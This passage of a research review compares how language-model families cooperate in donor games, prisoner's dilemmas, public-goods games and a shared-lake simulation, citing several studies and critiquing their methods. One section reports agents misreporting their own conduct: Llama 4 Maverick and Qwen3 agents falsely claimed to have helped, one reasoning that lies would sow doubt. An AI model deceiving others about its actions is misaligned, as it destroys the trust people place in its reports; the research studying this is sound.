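If r is exactly 1, it stays there. But if a few mistakes lower it to 0.98, it falls to 0.96, 0.92, 0.86 and 0.76 over the next four rounds and soon settles at 0.5. By then, a player who never helps is as likely to have a good reputation as one who always helps, so players gain nothing by helping.

Image scoring avoids this problem because observers who see the same action judge it the same way, whatever they think of the recipient. Claude 3.5 Haiku's norm is close to image scoring, and it supports moderate cooperation under either kind of reputation. So the best norm depends on how well information spreads, and so would a ranking of models by their norms.

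### Which models change their norms when prompted?

Pires and colleagues added instructions to the prompts for four models. Gemini 1.5 Pro and Llama 3.1 8B shifted a lot, Microsoft's Phi-4 shifted mainly under one of the instructions, and Qwen 2.5 7B hardly shifted.

When Gemini 1.5 Pro was told that the goal was to maximize cooperation, its approval of helping bad recipients rose from 62% to 87%, and its approval of refusing them fell from 70% to 44%. This moved it closer to image scoring, which supports only moderate cooperation when reputations are public. The model may have responded as if told to praise every act of cooperation.

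Asking Phi-4 to imagine itself as the donor raised its approval of refusing bad recipients from 53% to 84%. Asking Llama 3.1 8B to consider what would happen if everyone judged as it did made it disapprove of nearly all donors. Even its approval of donors who helped good recipients fell from 85% to 2%.

### Gossip among agents told to be selfish

*Talk, Judge, Cooperate* gave agents a stake in the outcome, which a model judging a story about two people doesn't have. Each group had nine agents running on the same model. Helping cost the donor 1 unit and gave the recipient 5, and agents could talk about one another afterwards. The game lasted 36 rounds, enough for each pair to meet once and each agent to have four chances to donate. The prompt described every agent as self-interested, far-sighted and rational, and defined its utility as its own expected payoff alone.

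In the version with gossip, the recipient posted a message about the donor to a log that every agent could read, in one of five tones from praise to harsh criticism. Without gossip, only the recipient knew what the donor had done. Some groups were told that the game would last 36 rounds and others that it would continue indefinitely, but it stopped after 36 rounds for all of them.

The prompt also set a discount factor, γ, which is the value of a unit in the next round relative to a unit now. An agent that alternates between helping and receiving help gets −1, 5, −1, 5 and so on. In a game without end, that is worth

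(5γ − 1) / (1 − γ²).

An agent that refuses once and never receives help again gets 0. Helping is therefore better than refusing only if γ is above 0.2 and other agents learn who refused and stop helping them. Steady cooperation yields about 198 units at the usual γ of 0.99 but loses half a unit at 0.1.

The table gives cooperation rates. A purely self-interested agent has a reason to help only in the "gossip, no known end" column.

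| Model | No gossip, no known end | Gossip, no known end | Gossip, known end | Gossip, no known end, γ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o Mini | 36% | 99% | 96% | 100% |
| o4-mini (OpenAI) | 0% | 98% | 2% | 1% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1, thinking off | 0% | 94% | 0% | 27% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1, thinking on | 0% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 8% | 60% | 0% | 50% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0% | 94% | 54% | 24% |
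| Qwen3-235B-Instruct | 0% | 69% | 0% | 4% |
| Kimi-K2-Instruct (Moonshot AI) | 0% | 73% | 0% | 52% |

Gossip raised cooperation for every model in the game without a known end. The largest contrast is between two OpenAI models, GPT-4o Mini and o4-mini, which behave almost identically when gossip makes helping worthwhile but very differently when future payoffs count for little. The order of the middle-ranked models means little because each figure averages only five runs, and the standard errors for Gemini and Qwen in the "gossip, no known end" column are above 20 points.

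*Talk, Judge, Cooperate* concludes that reasoning models cooperate when it benefits them, while chat models often cooperate even when it doesn't. DeepSeek-V3.1 offers the cleanest comparison because it ran in both modes, and the difference appeared only when γ was low. In the main runs, the prompts also helped the reasoning models by explaining how to find an equilibrium and recommending backward induction for games with a known end. An agent that defected throughout such a game may have been following that advice.

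Agents also differed in how honestly they gossiped. In one variant, donors could report on their own behavior. DeepSeek-V3.1 with thinking on always helped and always told the truth. Llama 4 Maverick helped 15% of the time and reported truthfully 15% of the time, which suggests that it almost always claimed to have helped. Qwen3-235B-Instruct never helped, and 36% of its reports were honest. One of its agents reasoned that others might be unsure whom to believe if its false claim contradicted the recipient's account.

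### Kindness, strategy or a mistake?

The 94–100% cooperation rates in the "gossip, no known end" column are consistent with two explanations. A model may have a prosocial default, meaning it is inclined to be kind even when kindness doesn't benefit it, or it may help because refusing would damage its reputation and lose it more later than it saves now.

The other columns help to separate them. With thinking on, DeepSeek-V3.1 stopped helping whenever it no longer benefited from doing so, as a good strategist would. In its written reasoning at γ = 0.5, it put the value of cooperation at about 2, matching the formula. The evidence for o4-mini is similar. Its cooperation fell to 20% when recipients could send only a 0 or a 1 with no agreed meaning, and rose to 99% once everyone knew that 1 meant approval.

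GPT-4o Mini's behavior is harder to explain. It kept helping when it knew when the game would end and when future payoffs were worth almost nothing, which looks like kindness. But its cooperation fell to 36% without gossip, so it helped more when others could hear about its choices, even when a good reputation had little value. One of its agents explained that its choice might encourage the recipient to cooperate in later rounds, and that lying might lose her trust. This is a poor argument from self-interest, because the two would never meet again. Some of the model's apparent kindness may therefore be bad strategy, although a model's stated reasons need not be the real cause of its choice.

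Agents can also defect because of mistakes. One Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite agent refused to help because it reasoned that nothing in the game could reward or punish it later, overlooking the gossip. Its refusal is therefore not evidence of selfishness.

Every agent was told to care only about its own payoff, so the zeros in the "no gossip" column don't show that those models lack a prosocial default. A model with such a default would also defect if it followed the instructions. A better test would compare neutral and selfish instructions, with and without gossip, and ask each agent beforehand whether it expects to gain from helping. If a model helps under neutral instructions when it correctly predicts that nobody will find out and that it will gain nothing, that is good evidence of a prosocial default. If it still helps under selfish instructions, the default also resists selfish prompting. If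 it helps only when others will hear about it and can respond, its cooperation depends on reputation.

*Talk, Judge, Cooperate* included no Claude model, so it can't explain why Claude 3.5 Sonnet was so generous in the generational donor game. Donors in that game knew that later donors would see what they gave. Hiding the donations would be a simple way to test how much that mattered.

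## Which families cooperate in repeated prisoner's dilemmas?

The donor-game ranking of Claude over Gemini over GPT only partly holds when the same two players meet repeatedly. Anthropic's larger models still cooperate most, but its small ones don't, and whether Gemini or GPT cooperates more depends on the version.

Cooperation in these games depends on direct reciprocity, not reputation. The three main studies use the same payoffs: 3 points each for mutual cooperation, 1 each for mutual defection, and 5 for a player who defects against a cooperator, who gets 0. Defecting against a cooperator therefore earns 2 points more than cooperating in that round. If the partner never cooperates again, the defector gets 1 point instead of 3 in every later round, so defecting raises the expected total only if the player expects fewer than one further round. When the game ends with probability w after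 each round, the expected number of further rounds is (1 − w)/w, which is nine at w = 0.1, three at 0.25, one at 0.5 and one third at 0.75.

### Affonso's comparison of 25 models

*Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026) is the widest comparison, covering 25 models from seven developers across 38 games. Ten of the games are cooperation games, including four versions of the prisoner's dilemma and three public goods games. Most games lasted ten rounds, and the prompt included the number of rounds. The models saw the full history of play, and their options were labeled with neutral letters such as J and F. The example prompt in the paper sets no goal, so the results are closer to the models' default behavior than those of most experiments.

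Sixteen models, mostly from the cheap tiers, played each other, copies of themselves and fixed strategies such as tit for tat, with five trials for each combination. Nine larger models played only the fixed strategies, with one trial each. The table gives the results for 20 of the 25 models.

| Model | Opponents | Cooperation rate | Rate after opponent cooperated | Rate after opponent defected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
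| Claude Opus 4.6 | Fixed strategies | 71.5% | 92.8% | 4.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Fixed strategies | 70.9% | 91.7% | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Fixed strategies | 70.4% | 90.4% | 4.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Fixed strategies | 69.0% | 88.7% | 8.8% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Fixed strategies | 56.2% | 77.5% | 2.8% |
| GPT-4.1 | Fixed strategies | 53.7% | 72.2% | 1.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | Fixed strategies | 48.4% | 64.8% | 4.8% |
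| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Fixed strategies | 35.7% | 62.8% | 0.4% |
| GPT-5.3 | Fixed strategies | 23.0% | 34.0% | 1.8% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | Models and fixed strategies | 56.8% | 83.6% | 0.3% |
| GPT-4o Mini | Models and fixed strategies | 50.3% | 67.2% | 18.3% |
| Qwen 3.5 Flash | Models and fixed strategies | 49.4% | 70.7% | 7.4% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Models and fixed strategies | 39.8% | 68.5% | 5.1% |
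| GPT-4.1 Mini | Models and fixed strategies | 38.5% | 62.9% | 5.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Models and fixed strategies | 28.5% | 54.0% | 11.1% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Models and fixed strategies | 19.9% | 14.3% | 22.2% |
| GPT-4.1 Nano | Models and fixed strategies | 15.1% | 35.0% | 5.9% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | Models and fixed strategies | 8.3% | 12.5% | 6.1% |
| GPT-5 Mini | Models and fixed strategies | 6.3% | 10.5% | 2.8% |
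| GPT-5 Nano | Models and fixed strategies | 1.5% | 2.1% | 1.0% |

The models differed much less in other kinds of game. Their coordination scores, for example, all fell between 0.62 and 0.85. Turning on a thinking mode barely changed cooperation. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated 39.3% of the time with thinking and 39.8% without, and Gemini 2.5 Flash cooperated 26.5% of the time with thinking and 28.5% without.

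Almost no models cooperate often after a defection, so they differ mostly in how they respond to cooperation. Claude Opus 4.6 nearly always reciprocates, while GPT-5 Nano almost never does.

Affonso calls the Gemini 3 models "grudge-holders" and compares them to grim trigger, a strategy that never cooperates again after a single defection. The figures can't establish that, because a strict tit-for-tat player would also cooperate 0% of the time after a defection. Telling the two apart requires data from rounds in which an opponent had returned to cooperation after defecting. GPT-4.1 also falls below the 3% cutoff for grudge-holders, but Affonso puts it in the same class as Claude.

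Llama 3.3 70B is the only model that cooperated more often after its opponent defected than after its opponent cooperated, with a gap of 8 percentage points. At these rates and the standard payoffs, an opponent would earn about 1.9 points per round against it by always defecting and about 0.4 by always cooperating. The gap is based on more than 3,000 decisions, so it is unlikely to be chance. It might still come from pooling different games and opponents, if Llama cooperated most in games where its opponents often defected.

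The labels are another possible cause. Affonso's description of the method suggests that the letter for cooperation could change between rounds, although the example prompt keeps it fixed. If it did change, a model that copied letters from the history could easily seem to do the opposite of its opponent.

### How much of Claude's lead comes from its opponents?

A model that returns cooperation will cooperate more when its opponents do. Claude Opus 4.6's opponents had cooperated in the previous round 72% of the time, and Claude Haiku 4.5's 50%. After the first round, Opus cooperated about 68% of the time and Haiku about 37%. If Haiku had responded to each move as it did but faced cooperation as often as Opus, it would have cooperated about 51% of the time. The difference in opponents could therefore explain nearly half of the gap between the two models. It probably explains somewhat less,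 because some of the fixed strategies reciprocate, so Opus caused some of the cooperation it faced.

Comparisons are fairer between models that faced the same kinds of opponents. Among the nine larger models, the four Claude models rank first to fourth. Among the other sixteen, Claude Haiku 4.5 ranks fourth, behind Gemini 3 Flash, GPT-4o Mini and Qwen 3.5 Flash. So Affonso's data support a lead for the larger Claude models but not for the family as a whole.

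Even the comparison among the larger models is imprecise. The number of cooperation games per model ranges from 56 for Gemini 3.1 Pro to 90 for GPT-5.3, so the models can't all have played the same set. The 95% confidence interval is 64–79% for Claude Opus 4.6 and 47–65% for Gemini 3 Pro. Four Claude models have nearly equal scores, which is stronger evidence than any one score alone.

Affonso calls the developer the dominant predictor of cooperation, but the published rates only weakly support this. If each model counts equally, the developer accounts for about 40% of the variance in cooperation rates, whereas assigning the 25 models to seven groups at random would account for about 25% on average. Grouping the models by which of the two designs they were in accounts for 36%, compared with about 4% expected by chance. The two designs differ in both model size and type of opponent, so this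 grouping can't show which of them matters.

Affonso also goes further and credits Anthropic's training for the consistency of the Claude models, while acknowledging that observational data can't identify the cause.

The trial counts in Affonso's main text don't add up. It gives 54,560 trials for the sixteen models and about 3,300 for the nine larger ones, but a total of only 51,906. The supplement's model-by-model counts sum to 47,969 and 3,937, which match that total. The 54,560 was probably the planned number. The 3,300 may date from before the two Gemini models were added to the group of nine, since the other seven have 3,297 trials between them. The total is therefore sound, but about 12% of the planned trials are missing, although Affonso describes the design as complete.

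It is also unclear which games the cooperation rates cover. Affonso describes them as an average over all ten cooperation games, but the paper's first figure labels them as prisoner's dilemma rates. The number of recorded decisions shows that every game included in the rates lasted exactly ten rounds. One of the ten cooperation games, about avoiding a crowded bar, was supposed to last twenty rounds, so it was either shortened or left out.

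### Did OpenAI's models become less cooperative?

Affonso reports that cooperation among OpenAI's models fell from 50.3% to 1.5% over successive generations. The sequence runs from GPT-4o Mini through GPT-4.1 Mini, GPT-4.1 Nano and GPT-5 Mini to GPT-5 Nano. Because it starts with a Mini model and ends with a Nano model, a cheaper tier, we can't separate the effects of generation and size.

The evidence supports a decline in cooperation among OpenAI's small models up to GPT-5, but not in the family as a whole. Cooperation fell from 50.3% to 38.5% to 6.3% across the Mini models and from 15.1% to 1.5% across the Nano models. The larger models show no steady trend. GPT-4.1 cooperated 53.7% of the time, GPT-5.3 23.0% and GPT-5.4 48.4%.

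A company moving from GPT-4o Mini to GPT-5 Mini would get a model that defects less than twice as often, with the rate rising from 49.7% to 93.7%. Affonso also warns, wrongly, that the new model would defect 33 times as often.

The rise among Google's small models is easier to interpret because Gemini 2.0 Flash, 2.5 Flash and 3 Flash belong to one tier and faced the same kinds of opponents. Their cooperation rose from 8.3% to 28.5% to 56.8%. But in the larger tier, Gemini 3.1 Pro cooperated much less than Gemini 3 Pro.

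### The rules that five models follow

A model's cooperation rate depends on its opponent's behavior as well as its own. In *Strategies of cooperation and defection in five large language models* (2026), Pal, Mallela and colleagues separated the two by asking each model what it would do in the first round and after each of the four possible outcomes of a round. They asked every question 50 times, using neutral labels, and told the models only that the game would last several rounds. The table gives the share of cooperative answers.

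| Model | First round | After mutual cooperation | After only the partner defected | After only the model defected | After mutual defection | Nearest known strategy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 100% | 100% | 0% | 100% | 100% | Forgiver |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 82% | 100% | 0% | 2% | 42% | Win-stay, lose-shift |
| GPT-4o | 100% | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% | Grim trigger |
| GPT-5 | 100% | 100% | 0% | 54% | 100% | Between Forgiver and win-stay, lose-shift |
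| Llama 3.3 70B | 100% | 100% | 26% | 98% | 56% | Generous tit for tat |

Forgiver defects only in the round after it cooperated and its partner defected. Win-stay, lose-shift repeats its last move if that earned 3 or 5 points and switches if it earned 0 or 1. Generous tit for tat plays tit for tat but sometimes cooperates after its partner defects.

All five models sustain cooperation with copies of themselves, although Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes starts badly. They differ mainly in how they recover from a defection. The percentages are less precise than they look, because Pal and colleagues chose settings that make the models' answers nearly deterministic. Asking the same question 50 times under those settings is weak evidence of how a model would respond to a different wording.

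Pal and colleagues then tested whether an opponent could do better against each rule than the rule does against itself. If no opponent can, the rule is a Nash equilibrium. All five rules are Nash equilibria in a game that never ends, but only those of GPT-4o and Llama remain so when the game has a 1% chance of ending after each round.

Claude's rule, Forgiver, shows why. Against a partner that always defects, Forgiver cooperates and gets nothing, then defects in the next round. After this mutual defection it cooperates again, and the cycle repeats. The partner earns 5 and 1 in alternate rounds, averaging 3, the same as it would earn by cooperating. If the game has a chance w of ending after each round, defecting earns more because the 5 comes first. At w = 0.01, a defector expects about 301 points and a cooperator 300, so the rule only narrowly fails to make cooperation the better choice.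 At w = 0.5, a defector expects 7.3 points and a cooperator 6.

When Pal and colleagues raised the stated probability that the game would end from 0.01 to 0.5, Claude Sonnet 4 did not change its rule, and Llama played grim trigger at every value. GPT-5's cooperation rate fell from 86% to 18% after rounds in which it alone defected, and from 100% to 64% after mutual defection. Gemini 2.5 Pro's first-round cooperation rate fell from 98% to either 20% or 46%, as two tables in the supplement give different final values. GPT-4o's cooperation rate after mutual defection rose and fell without a clear pattern.

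Raising the payoffs for defection gave a similar result. In this version, each player earned 10 points for mutual cooperation and x for mutual defection, and a player who defected against a cooperator earned 10 + x. A player that always defects against Forgiver averages 5 + x points, which exceeds 10 once x is above 5. Claude Sonnet 4 still played Forgiver at x = 9, where such an opponent would average 14 points and Claude would average 4.5. Gemini's first-round cooperation fell from 100% at x = 0 to 10% at x = 9.

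Claude Sonnet 4's strategy was harder to exploit when Pal and colleagues described the last two rounds to it instead of only the last one. If its partner had exploited it in one round and both had defected in the next, Claude defected once more before trying cooperation again. A partner that always defects would then earn a repeating 5, 1, 1, an average of 2.3 per round, which is less than it would earn by cooperating. So Claude had seemed easy to exploit partly because it was shown only the last round.

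Pal and colleagues also calculated how the five rules would score against one another in 15 versions of the game. Claude's rule, Forgiver, won 12 of them when each rule also played itself. Forgiver does well against these rules because it can recover from Gemini's occasional opening defection, whereas GPT-4o's grim trigger never cooperates again. But none of the five rules always defects, and Forgiver does worst against opponents that do.

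### Cooperation in the last round

Defecting in the last round does not require the long chain of reasoning that backward induction does. As Pal and colleagues point out, defection in that round earns more whatever the player believes about its partner. A model that cooperates in the last round may value the partner's payoff, be following a habit of returning cooperation, or be ignoring the round number.

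Affonso recorded cooperation round by round. All seven models below faced only fixed strategies.

| Model | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 9 | Round 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100% | 71% | 56% | 57% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 100% | 69% | 65% | 56% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 100% | 69% | 59% | 59% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 100% | 67% | 61% | 32% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 87% | 67% | 54% | 0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 63% | 45% | 30% | 0% |
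| GPT-4.1 | 90% | 66% | 47% | 2% |

The Claude models' cooperation fell mostly right after round 1, once they had seen which opponents defected. Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated in 57% of games (41 of 72) in round 10, about as often as in round 9, so it seems to have treated the last round like any other. People typically cooperate 10–20% of the time in the last round of such games, according to research that Affonso cites.

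This isn't true of every large Claude model, since Claude Sonnet 4.5's cooperation fell by almost half in the last round. Gemini 3 Pro cooperated in most games until round 9 and in none in round 10. Two models can therefore have fairly similar overall cooperation rates but differ completely in the last round, when the partner can no longer retaliate.

Pal and colleagues had five models play ten-round games against one another and against copies of themselves, with one game for each pairing. When the prompt specified exactly ten rounds, only GPT-5 defected, and only in the last round. Against a cooperating partner, it scored 32 points to the partner's 27. When the prompt specified at least ten rounds, all five models cooperated throughout.

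Affonso suggests that the Claude models cooperate in the last round because they value cooperation for its own sake, but acknowledges that they may simply not tend to use backward induction. Pal and colleagues tested models in a one-shot game, which has the same incentives as a last round. Claude Sonnet 4, an earlier model, defected in all 50 trials, which is evidence against the idea that it values cooperation for its own sake. GPT-4o and GPT-5 also defected in all 50 trials, while Gemini 2.5 Pro cooperated in 8 and Llama in all 50.

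If Claude Sonnet 4 valued any partner's payoff enough to give up 2 points, it should have cooperated in the single game too. It may instead have been continuing a pattern, or repaying a partner that had cooperated nine times. Testing Claude Opus 4.6 on the single game would show whether the same is true of the newer model.

The last-round results also suggest that newer Gemini and GPT models are more likely to defect at the end. Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4o cooperated in round 10, while Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5 defected. However, the two studies used different prompts. Pal and colleagues asked for only a single letter, so GPT-4o could not reason before answering, while Affonso's models could write out their reasoning.

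### Tournaments with an uncertain end

In *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models*, Payne and Alloui-Cros (2025) tested whether models could survive among competitors when nobody knew which round would be the last. Their main tournaments began with 24 agents: two copies each of ten classic strategies, an OpenAI model and a Google model. Every agent played every other. The models' prompt included an instruction to maximize their total score and the probability that the match would end after each round.

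After each of five phases, Payne and Alloui-Cros gave successful strategies more copies and unsuccessful ones fewer. They divided each strategy's score by the average score, squared the result, multiplied it by the strategy's number of copies, and rounded. A strategy with two copies that scored 20% above average would get 2 × 1.2² = 2.88 copies, which rounds to 3. If it scored less than half the average, it would disappear.

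Four tournaments tested two pairs of models, GPT-3.5 Turbo with Gemini 1.5 Flash and the newer GPT-4o Mini with Gemini 2.5 Flash. Each pair played one tournament with a 10% chance of a match ending after each round and one with a 25% chance. Two more tournaments tested the newer pair under harder conditions, one by raising that chance to 75% and the other by adding a random player in every phase. In a seventh, Claude 3 Haiku joined the newer pair against a program that tries to work out its opponent's strategy.

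When the chance that a match ends after each round is 10% or 25%, the threat of retaliation gives a self-interested player good reason to cooperate. At 75%, a player who defects gains 2 points and loses only about 0.7 to expected retaliation. Gemini 2.5 Flash adapted as a self-interested player should, with its cooperation falling to 2.2%, according to The Decoder's *Researchers reveal that AI models have distinct strategic fingerprints*. GPT-4o Mini still cooperated almost every time, and the selection rule eliminated it. The prompt had asked for a high score, so GPT-4o Mini did not follow the instruction well, whatever its reason for cooperating.

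The families also differed in how often they cooperated after a partner had taken advantage of them. The Decoder reports that Gemini did so about 3% of the time, OpenAI's models 16–47% and Claude 3 Haiku 63%. Payne and Alloui-Cros call Claude the most forgiving of the three, but it still outperformed GPT-4o Mini.

That conclusion about Claude rests on one small model from 2024 in a single tournament, where cooperation was common and the game had a 10% chance of ending after each round. Claude was never tested with the 75% chance of ending, the condition in which GPT-4o Mini was eliminated. Payne and Alloui-Cros also ran each tournament in the main comparison only once, so the survival results are weaker evidence than the nearly 32,000 individual decisions. Pal and colleagues add that the response rates aren't rules in the strict sense, because the models could see up to 20 earlier moves and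 may have been reacting to any of them.

GPT-4o Mini also appears in Affonso's data, where it cooperated after 18% of defections. That is within the range from the tournaments, although Affonso counted every defection, not only those against a cooperating model. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated after 5%, compared with 63% for Claude 3 Haiku, so forgiveness does not seem stable even within one tier of the Claude family.

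### Where the three studies agree

| Question | Payne and Alloui-Cros | Pal and colleagues | Affonso | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Which family cooperates most? | Claude, from one small model | No clear leader | Claude among larger models, Gemini 3 Flash among the rest | Partial |
| Does OpenAI or Google cooperate more? | OpenAI | OpenAI, slightly, in the first round | Depends on version and tier | None on a fixed order |
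| Does Gemini cooperate after a partner defects? | About 3% of the time after the partner exploits it | Never after the partner alone defects, 42% after mutual defection | 0.3–11% | Broad: rarely, except after mutual defection |
| Does Claude cooperate after a partner defects? | About 63% after the partner exploits it (3 Haiku) | Never after the partner alone defects, always after mutual defection (Sonnet 4) | 4–9% (4.5 and 4.6 models) | None |
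| Do models cooperate less when the game is likely to end sooner? | Gemini does, GPT-4o Mini hardly does | Gemini and GPT-5 do, Claude and Llama don't | Not tested | Yes for Gemini |
| Do models cooperate in an announced last round? | Not tested | All but GPT-5 | Most large Claude models often do; Gemini 3 Pro, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-4.1 almost never do | Yes for Claude, no for Gemini |
| How does Llama 3.3 70B play? | Not tested | Cooperates in every round of the ten-round games | Cooperates 20% of the time, and more after a defection | None |

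## Which families keep a public good, a commons or a simulated town going?

A player in a repeated prisoner's dilemma can withdraw cooperation from a defector alone, but withdrawing it in a group hurts everyone, including the members who did their share. No model family has kept every kind of group going. Llama 3.3 70B sustained a public good, and the best GPT and Claude models of 2024 preserved a shared resource in about half of their runs. In 2026, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash each kept a simulated town of ten agents alive, though assault and arson were common in Gemini's town. The experiments tested different models, so the results can't be combined into one ranking.

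Groups also collapse for different reasons. Members may defect, taking the benefit and leaving the burden to others until nothing is left. They may destroy one another's resources. Or they may neglect the work needed to survive, even if nobody cheats or attacks anyone. Only defection is a failure to cooperate in the usual sense, and a survival rate doesn't show which of the three caused a collapse.

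### A public good with optional punishment

In *Corrupted by Reasoning*, Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025) had seven copies of a model play 15 rounds of a public goods game. In every round, each agent joined one of two institutions and decided how many of its 20 tokens to contribute there. The game multiplied each institution's contributions by 1.6 and split the result equally among its members. If all seven agents join the same institution, an agent gets back only 1.6/7, or about 0.23 tokens, for each token it contributes.

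In the sanctioning institution, members could then spend a second allowance of 20 tokens on rewards and punishments. Each token raised another member's payoff by one or lowered it by three. The sanction-free institution had no such stage. Agents couldn't talk, and their labels changed every round, so they couldn't track a free rider from one round to the next. The prompt explained the rules but didn't give the agents a goal.

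The reported payoffs suggest that everyone received the second allowance, not just members of the sanctioning institution, as the paper describes. A members-only allowance would have made that institution attractive for the money alone. Agents running OpenAI's o1-mini averaged 40 tokens per round, but they joined the sanctioning institution only 28% of the time, so they could have averaged at most about 29 if the other institution had paid no allowance.

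| Model | Average contribution (of 20) | Joined sanctioning institution | Average payoff per round | Pattern over time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 18.7 | 100% | 46.8 | Increasingly cooperative |
| GPT-4o Mini | 14.9 | 59% | 41.4 | Increasingly cooperative |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 14.3 | 98% | 45.7 | Increasingly cooperative |
| GPT-4o | 13.7 | 98% | 48.1 | Increasingly cooperative |
| o3-mini, high effort | 12.6 | 70% | 37.0 | Unstable |
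| o3-mini, medium effort | 11.1 | 100% | 41.5 | No change |
| o3-mini, low effort | 9.3 | 43% | 43.7 | No change |
| o1-preview | 9.2 | 48% | 43.5 | Unstable |
| o1-mini | 5.4 | 28% | 39.8 | Increasingly defecting |

The largest contrast is between Llama 3.3 70B and o1-mini. Llama's agents contributed 94% of their tokens, slightly more than the human players in the 2006 experiment that inspired the game. The o1-mini agents contributed five tokens or fewer in 69% of cases, and cooperation collapsed through defection as their contributions fell towards zero. One of them correctly explained that the sanction-free institution couldn't enforce cooperation, so contributing nothing would maximize its payoff.

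A Llama agent wrote that contributing all 20 tokens would maximize the project's earnings and, by extension, its own. That is wrong if we look only at the project, because a member who contributes everything loses about 15 tokens. But the agent added that other members might reward it, and they may well have.

The payoffs allow a rough estimate of how much Llama's agents rewarded one another. Without sanctions, they would have averaged about 51.2 tokens, but their actual average was 4.4 tokens lower. Rewards only move tokens between members, while each token spent on punishment lowers the group's total by four, so each agent spent about one token per round on punishment. If the published ratio counts tokens, they gave about 17 reward tokens for every punishment token, or roughly 18 per agent per round. If most of those went to high contributors, even a selfish agent would have done better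 by contributing, so the contributions can't show whether Llama's agents were being kind.

People in the 2006 experiment punished more than they rewarded, whereas every model did the opposite. GPT-4o contributed much less than Llama but earned slightly more, because its agents almost never punished. At high reasoning effort, o3-mini earned less than the 40 tokens that agents would get by contributing nothing and neither punishing nor rewarding one another. Its agents contributed reasonably well, but by the same calculation they each spent between two and three tokens per round on punishment, which destroyed more than their contributions had created.

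Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues ran most models five times, but o1-preview and o3-mini at high effort only once. The "unstable" category contains only these two models, so it is based on two runs. The contrast between Llama and o1-mini is better supported, since it persisted when the researchers changed the game's parameters and when they presented the game as a story. They tested no Claude or Gemini model, and all the reasoning models came from OpenAI, so measuring the effect of reasoning training requires closer comparisons within one family.

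The result also doesn't show that Llama 3.3 70B is cooperative in general, since it usually defected in Affonso's games.

### Sharing a lake

Members of a group can ruin a public good by giving too little, or a commons by taking too much. *Cooperate or Collapse* (Piatti, Jin and colleagues, 2024) introduced GovSim, in which five agents running the same model share a lake that holds up to 100 tons of fish. Each month, the agents privately choose their catches, then see what everyone took and discuss it. The remaining fish then double, up to the 100-ton limit. If the stock falls below five tons, it never recovers.

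A full lake can supply each agent with 10 tons every month, because the remaining 50 tons double to 100. If each agent takes 20 tons in the first month, the lake is empty before they can talk. Piatti and colleagues applied the same growth rule to a pasture and a polluted river. They ran each version five times per model, and each run lasted 12 months or until collapse.

| Model | Runs that lasted 12 months (of 15) | Survival rate |
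|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 8 | 53.3% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 7 | 46.7% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 6 | 40.0% |
| Qwen-110B | 3 | 20.0% |
| GPT-4 | 1 | 6.7% |
| Claude 3 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku, GPT-3.5, Llama 3 8B, Llama 3 70B, Qwen-72B, Mistral 7B, Mixtral 8x7B | 0 | 0% |

The top three models are only one run apart, so the table doesn't establish that GPT did better than Claude. Differences within families are much larger. Claude 3 Opus survived seven times, while the two smaller Claude 3 models never did. All these models are more than two years old, so the survival rates are mainly of historical interest.

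Piatti and colleagues attribute most of the collapses to models failing to foresee the long-term effects of taking too much. When they asked models to choose a catch without group discussion, even the best chose a sustainable amount no more than 30% of the time. Models that did better on this and three related tests also sustained the resource for longer. Those correlations could partly reflect general ability, but adding information to the prompt also had a large effect. When Piatti and colleagues told agents that the resource would shrink if everyone took more than a stated amount, groups survived four months longer on average.

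They call this universalization, after the moral question "What if everybody does that?" But the sentence also gives the agents a number they would otherwise have to work out, so we can't tell whether the moral idea or the number helped. Either way, many of these collapses looked like defection but came at least partly from miscalculation, since even a selfish agent that planned ahead would want the lake to last.

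Communication also helped the four most successful models, which overused the resource by 22% more without it. But their groups were still fragile. When a newcomer told to care only about its own profit joined four GPT-4o agents, the survival rate fell from 53.3% to 33.3%.

### What the reproduction changed

In *Reproducibility Study of "Cooperate or Collapse"*, Curvo, Dragomir and colleagues (2025) repeated the fishing version with three runs per model. GPT-4o and GPT-4 Turbo survived every time. This is consistent with their original survival rates of 53.3% and 40.0%, which also include the harder pasture and pollution versions. Curvo and colleagues left out Claude because of the cost, so they did not check the result for Claude 3 Opus.

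A group can sustain the lake without using it well. GPT-4o's agents sustained it partly by fishing too little. They caught only 71 tons each over the year, while GPT-4 Turbo's agents caught the maximum of 120.

Curvo and colleagues also tested newer models. DeepSeek-V3 survived all three runs, but GPT-4o Mini's agents took 20 tons each and emptied the lake in the first month. When given the universalization sentence, they survived every run and caught the maximum. The sentence added no penalty for greed, so poor planning explains GPT-4o Mini's failure better than a settled preference for taking more.

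The framing had an even larger effect. In another version, which Curvo and colleagues describe as mathematically equivalent to the fishing game, the agents shared a house and had to remove trash before it became unlivable. Of the 11 models that played both games, three survived every fishing run and eight survived every trash run. Agents sometimes discussed taking turns in the trash game but never did when fishing. Curvo and colleagues suggest that the difference reflects loss aversion, meaning that the models tried harder to avoid a loss than to secure a gain. The models' training data may also include a lot of text about sharing household chores. Whatever the explanation, a model's survival in the fishing game is a poor guide to how it would manage other shared resources.

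Curvo and colleagues then mixed models within a group:

| Group | Average survival (of 12 months) | Survival rate |
|---|---|---|
| 4 DeepSeek-V3, 1 GPT-4o Mini | 12.0 | 100% |
| 3 DeepSeek-V3, 2 GPT-4o Mini | 6.3 | About 33% |
| 2 DeepSeek-V3, 3 GPT-4o Mini | 1.0 | 0% |
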